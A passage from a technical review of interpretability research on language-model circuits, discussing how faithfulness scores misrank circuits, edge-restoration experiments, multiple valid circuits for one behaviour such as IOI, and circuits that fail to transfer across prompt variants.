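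On Greater-Than, Q measures how often the circuit predicts a later year, not whether it agrees with the model. A circuit that corrects one of the model's mistakes therefore scores higher on Q, while KL divergence rightly penalises it for behaving differently from the model.

Many of the reversals are also small. With 100 test prompts and three replacements each, one answer on IOI changes Q by 0.33 points. Among the 959 reversals in the first column of discovered circuits, the median loss was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300. Only 36 lost at least five points, which is less than 1% of all 5,316 pairs. If a circuit truly agreed with the model 98% of the time, its measured Q would have a standard error of about 0.8 points even if all 300 answers were independent. Using the same prompts for both circuits cancels some of this noise, but many "better" and "worse" labels could still change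 with new prompts. When two circuits are equally good, noise will usually give one of them a higher Q, and the other will have the better faithfulness score about half the time.

These objections apply much less when the replacement values are zeros. On Greater-Than, the average loss of 25.5 points among edited circuits is far too large to be noise, and the change from 4.4% to 53.4% comes from changing only the replacement values in the faithfulness score. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against ranking circuits with zeros, but weaker evidence against the usual replacement from other prompts, where serious errors are rare.

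### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovered circuits to test whether context distortion causes the reversals. The original faithfulness test used activations from other prompts for 50 pairs, averages for 25, and zeros for 25. Each pair had a loss of at least 0.5 points and was misranked on both sets of prompts. The average loss was 3.36 points, and two pairs on the acronym task accounted for about a third of the total loss.

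They then restored some of the edges outside the circuits to their values in the intact model. At each of five levels, from 80% down to 5% of the receiving components, they selected components at random ten times and restored all the excluded edges into them. A restoration counted as a repair if it gave the circuit with the higher original Q the better faithfulness score on both sets of prompts.

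This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had used activations from other prompts. Restoring 80% of the components repaired 92 pairs, and restoring 5% repaired 60. At the 5% level, the median successful restoration changed only 17 edges.

The result shows that faithfulness rankings can depend on a few signals outside the circuit, but it doesn't show that those signals caused the original mistake. Restoring every excluded edge would make both circuits identical to the intact model, and their scores would tie. Restoring 80% of the components brings both circuits much closer to the intact model, and a small remaining difference could then favour either one. If each attempt had a 22% chance of reversing the ranking for reasons unrelated to the mistake, at least one of ten independent attempts would correct the ranking in about 92% of pairs.

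A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reversed their ranking. Geng and colleagues did not run this control or, as they note, any matched random controls. They point out that restored signals can give a circuit information it would not have computed itself, so they don't propose restoration as a new faithfulness score.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

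Even a score that ranked every pair of circuits correctly might not identify one circuit as the right one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of its two inputs. It contained 85 circuits that made no errors when run alone. For each of these circuits, an average of 536 different assignments of logic gates to its neurons matched the neurons' values.

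When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations (combinations of circuit and logic gates) rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so large models that learn many tasks may have fewer possible explanations for each one. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

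These counts overstate how many different mechanisms there are. A circuit only had to work to be counted, so the 85 can include versions of the same smaller circuit with unnecessary parts added. But Méloux and colleagues report that more than one explanation remained even when they chose only the sparsest circuits.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, researchers looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small by finding one circuit, penalising its edges and searching again. This produced two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the distinct edges in the two circuits. The paper calls this overlap close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

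Circuits for the full task that share few edges may still rely on the same short path, because a small overlap can include the edges that matter most. In the same experiments, removing three particular edges from the discovered IOI circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers banned those edges from the search, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the full task, but they did find good circuits after splitting the prompts by the order of the two names.

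The objective also affects how much the circuits vary. With Edge Pruning on IOI, some pairs of circuits found using a loss based only on the task shared as little as 6% of their combined edges. Matching the model's full output distribution raised that minimum to 34%, so a stricter objective rules out some alternative circuits, but far from all of them.

Makou and colleagues varied only the frequency of the words in a copying task and found that different edges do not necessarily mean different mechanisms. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small models to use one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. Removing components confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference in those models.

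Whether it matters that several circuits work depends on what they are used for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts or controls behaviour well enough. One working circuit may be enough for prediction, but removing a behaviour requires finding every circuit that can produce it.

### Circuits that depend on the prompts

A circuit can also be faithful on the prompts used to find it but fail on similar ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, published in May 2026, reports tests on 32 variants of four tasks. Variants of the same task differ in features such as sentence structure, the number of people or the type of label. The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant and tested it on others.

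They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one transferred in 86, and neither transferred in seven. In the largest failure they highlight, Qwen2.5-7B read which object was in each of several boxes and answered a question about one box. A circuit found using questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

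This doesn't contradict the results on word frequency. Changing how common the words are keeps the prompt's structure the same, while asking about the eighth object may require a different way of finding the answer. But some of the transfer failures could come from circuit selection. The researchers kept the top 5% of edges, and an edge that both variants need might score above the cut-off for only one of them. They also counted any loss larger than the estimated noise as a failure, so some failures could involve a much smaller loss than the one in the boxes example.

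High faithfulness on a mixed set of prompts can hide the fact that a circuit combines two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found from equal numbers of addition and object-in-box prompts had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes but 0.12 on addition. In the mixed circuit, 98% of the edges came from at least one of these two separate circuits.

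A partial remedy is to group prompts by which edges have high attribution scores, then find a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, this grouping largely separated the two variants. The circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven, while circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other pairs, grouping by attribution scores was not consistently better than random grouping.

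### What better search can fix

Better search helps when the score already ranks circuits correctly. In the small models with known circuits, faithfulness measured with activations from other prompts usually ranked the true circuit above damaged versions of it. Repeated searches, or searches with a penalty on overlap, can also reveal alternative circuits. Choosing between alternatives with equal scores requires another criterion, such as simplicity or success on new prompts.

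Whichever search method they use, researchers have to decide which replacement values to use and whether matching answers matters more than matching probabilities. A search for one circuit also can't separate two mechanisms if its objective rewards a circuit for containing both. To separate them, researchers have to split the prompts first or search for more than one circuit.

Where the faithfulness score is wrong, a stronger search may make matters worse by finding circuits that score well because of its errors. Geng and colleagues' IOI results are weak evidence of this. With activations from other prompts, 8 of 180 randomly edited circuits had higher faithfulness but lower Q than the published circuit, compared with 23 of 30 circuits found by EAP-IG. For those 23, Q was usually lower by only a few answers out of 300.

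Khadka guards against this kind of error by checking that removing the circuit from the full model destroys the behaviour and that a random circuit of the same size is unfaithful. These checks can show that a circuit's high score is meaningless, but they can't show which of two circuits is better when both pass.
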